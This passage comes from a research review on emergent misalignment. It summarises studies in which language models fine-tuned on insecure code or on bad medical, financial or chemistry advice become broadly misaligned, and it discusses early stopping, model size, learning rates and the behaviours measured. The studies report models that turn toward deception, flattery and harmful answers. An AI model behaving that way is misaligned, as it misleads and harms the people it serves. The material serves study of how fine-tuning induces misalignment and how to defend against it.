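Training on bad medical advice gave a very different result, with all 12 models becoming misaligned. None had a safe checkpoint after 90% of the improvement in training loss, and the average safe checkpoint came at 38.6% of that improvement. The 38.6% figure isn't directly comparable with the ones for code, which measure coding skill rather than loss. Many of the test sentences concern harm and human safety, so some of the misalignment may be close to what the medical data taught.

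### How common the effect is

The finding of two models in twelve applies to insecure code, which is apparently one of the weaker triggers of misalignment. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 4.0% of general questions after training on insecure code, compared with 20% to 26% after training on the three kinds of advice. Training on secure code alone produced 1.3%, so the security holes do not account for all of the 4.0%.

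Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect mostly in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity across 13 models, including GPT-4o. They acknowledge that the two largest effects could be driving that correlation. There is no general size threshold, since training on bad medical advice affected all their models, including one with 4 billion parameters. Kaczér and colleagues cite work that produced the effect in models with half a billion parameters.

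Schreiber and Goldstein also made fewer updates, about 43 in one pass over the data compared with about 340 for Kaczér and colleagues, based on the batch sizes each team reports. If misalignment grows as training continues, that difference could explain some of the disagreement, although the learning rates also differed.

Zhang and colleagues found less room for early stopping. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Phi-4 on insecure code, bad financial and medical advice, and several other datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as the training loss fell. They then trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping one would better confine the bad behaviour to finance. On the largest sets of test questions, no run scored more than about four points out of 100 higher on alignment than a run with a higher loss.

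This need not contradict the results on code. Schreiber and Goldstein measured a skill that levels off once the model reliably writes insecure code, but the loss can keep falling after that as the model copies the examples' wording more closely. A developer who needs only the skill can stop training when it levels off. Zhang and colleagues' evidence suggests that training further to fit the demonstrations as closely as possible would increase misalignment.

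Fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment even when the demonstrations aren't deliberately harmful. Zhang and colleagues took chemistry questions from a public website and trained on either the lowest-voted or the highest-voted answers. Both sets led to some broad misalignment, though the lowest-voted answers caused more. Good chemistry answers contain no bad conduct to imitate, so part of the effect may come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training.

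Small features of the data can also change the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced misalignment in models and then seemed to remove it almost at once with a few aligned examples. Much of that quick recovery came from a difference in response length between the two datasets. When the lengths were matched, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. Interleaved data could mislead a developer in the same way if the added answers are much longer or shorter than the harmful ones.

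A single misalignment rate also may not show which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded items on the training subject, and for 12 of the datasets they trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no effect, so the test prompts alone were not causing the misbehaviour. Models with nearly the same rate on the original eight questions differed substantially in which behaviours had worsened. A defence tuned to lower that rate could therefore leave some of the eight behaviours as bad as before.
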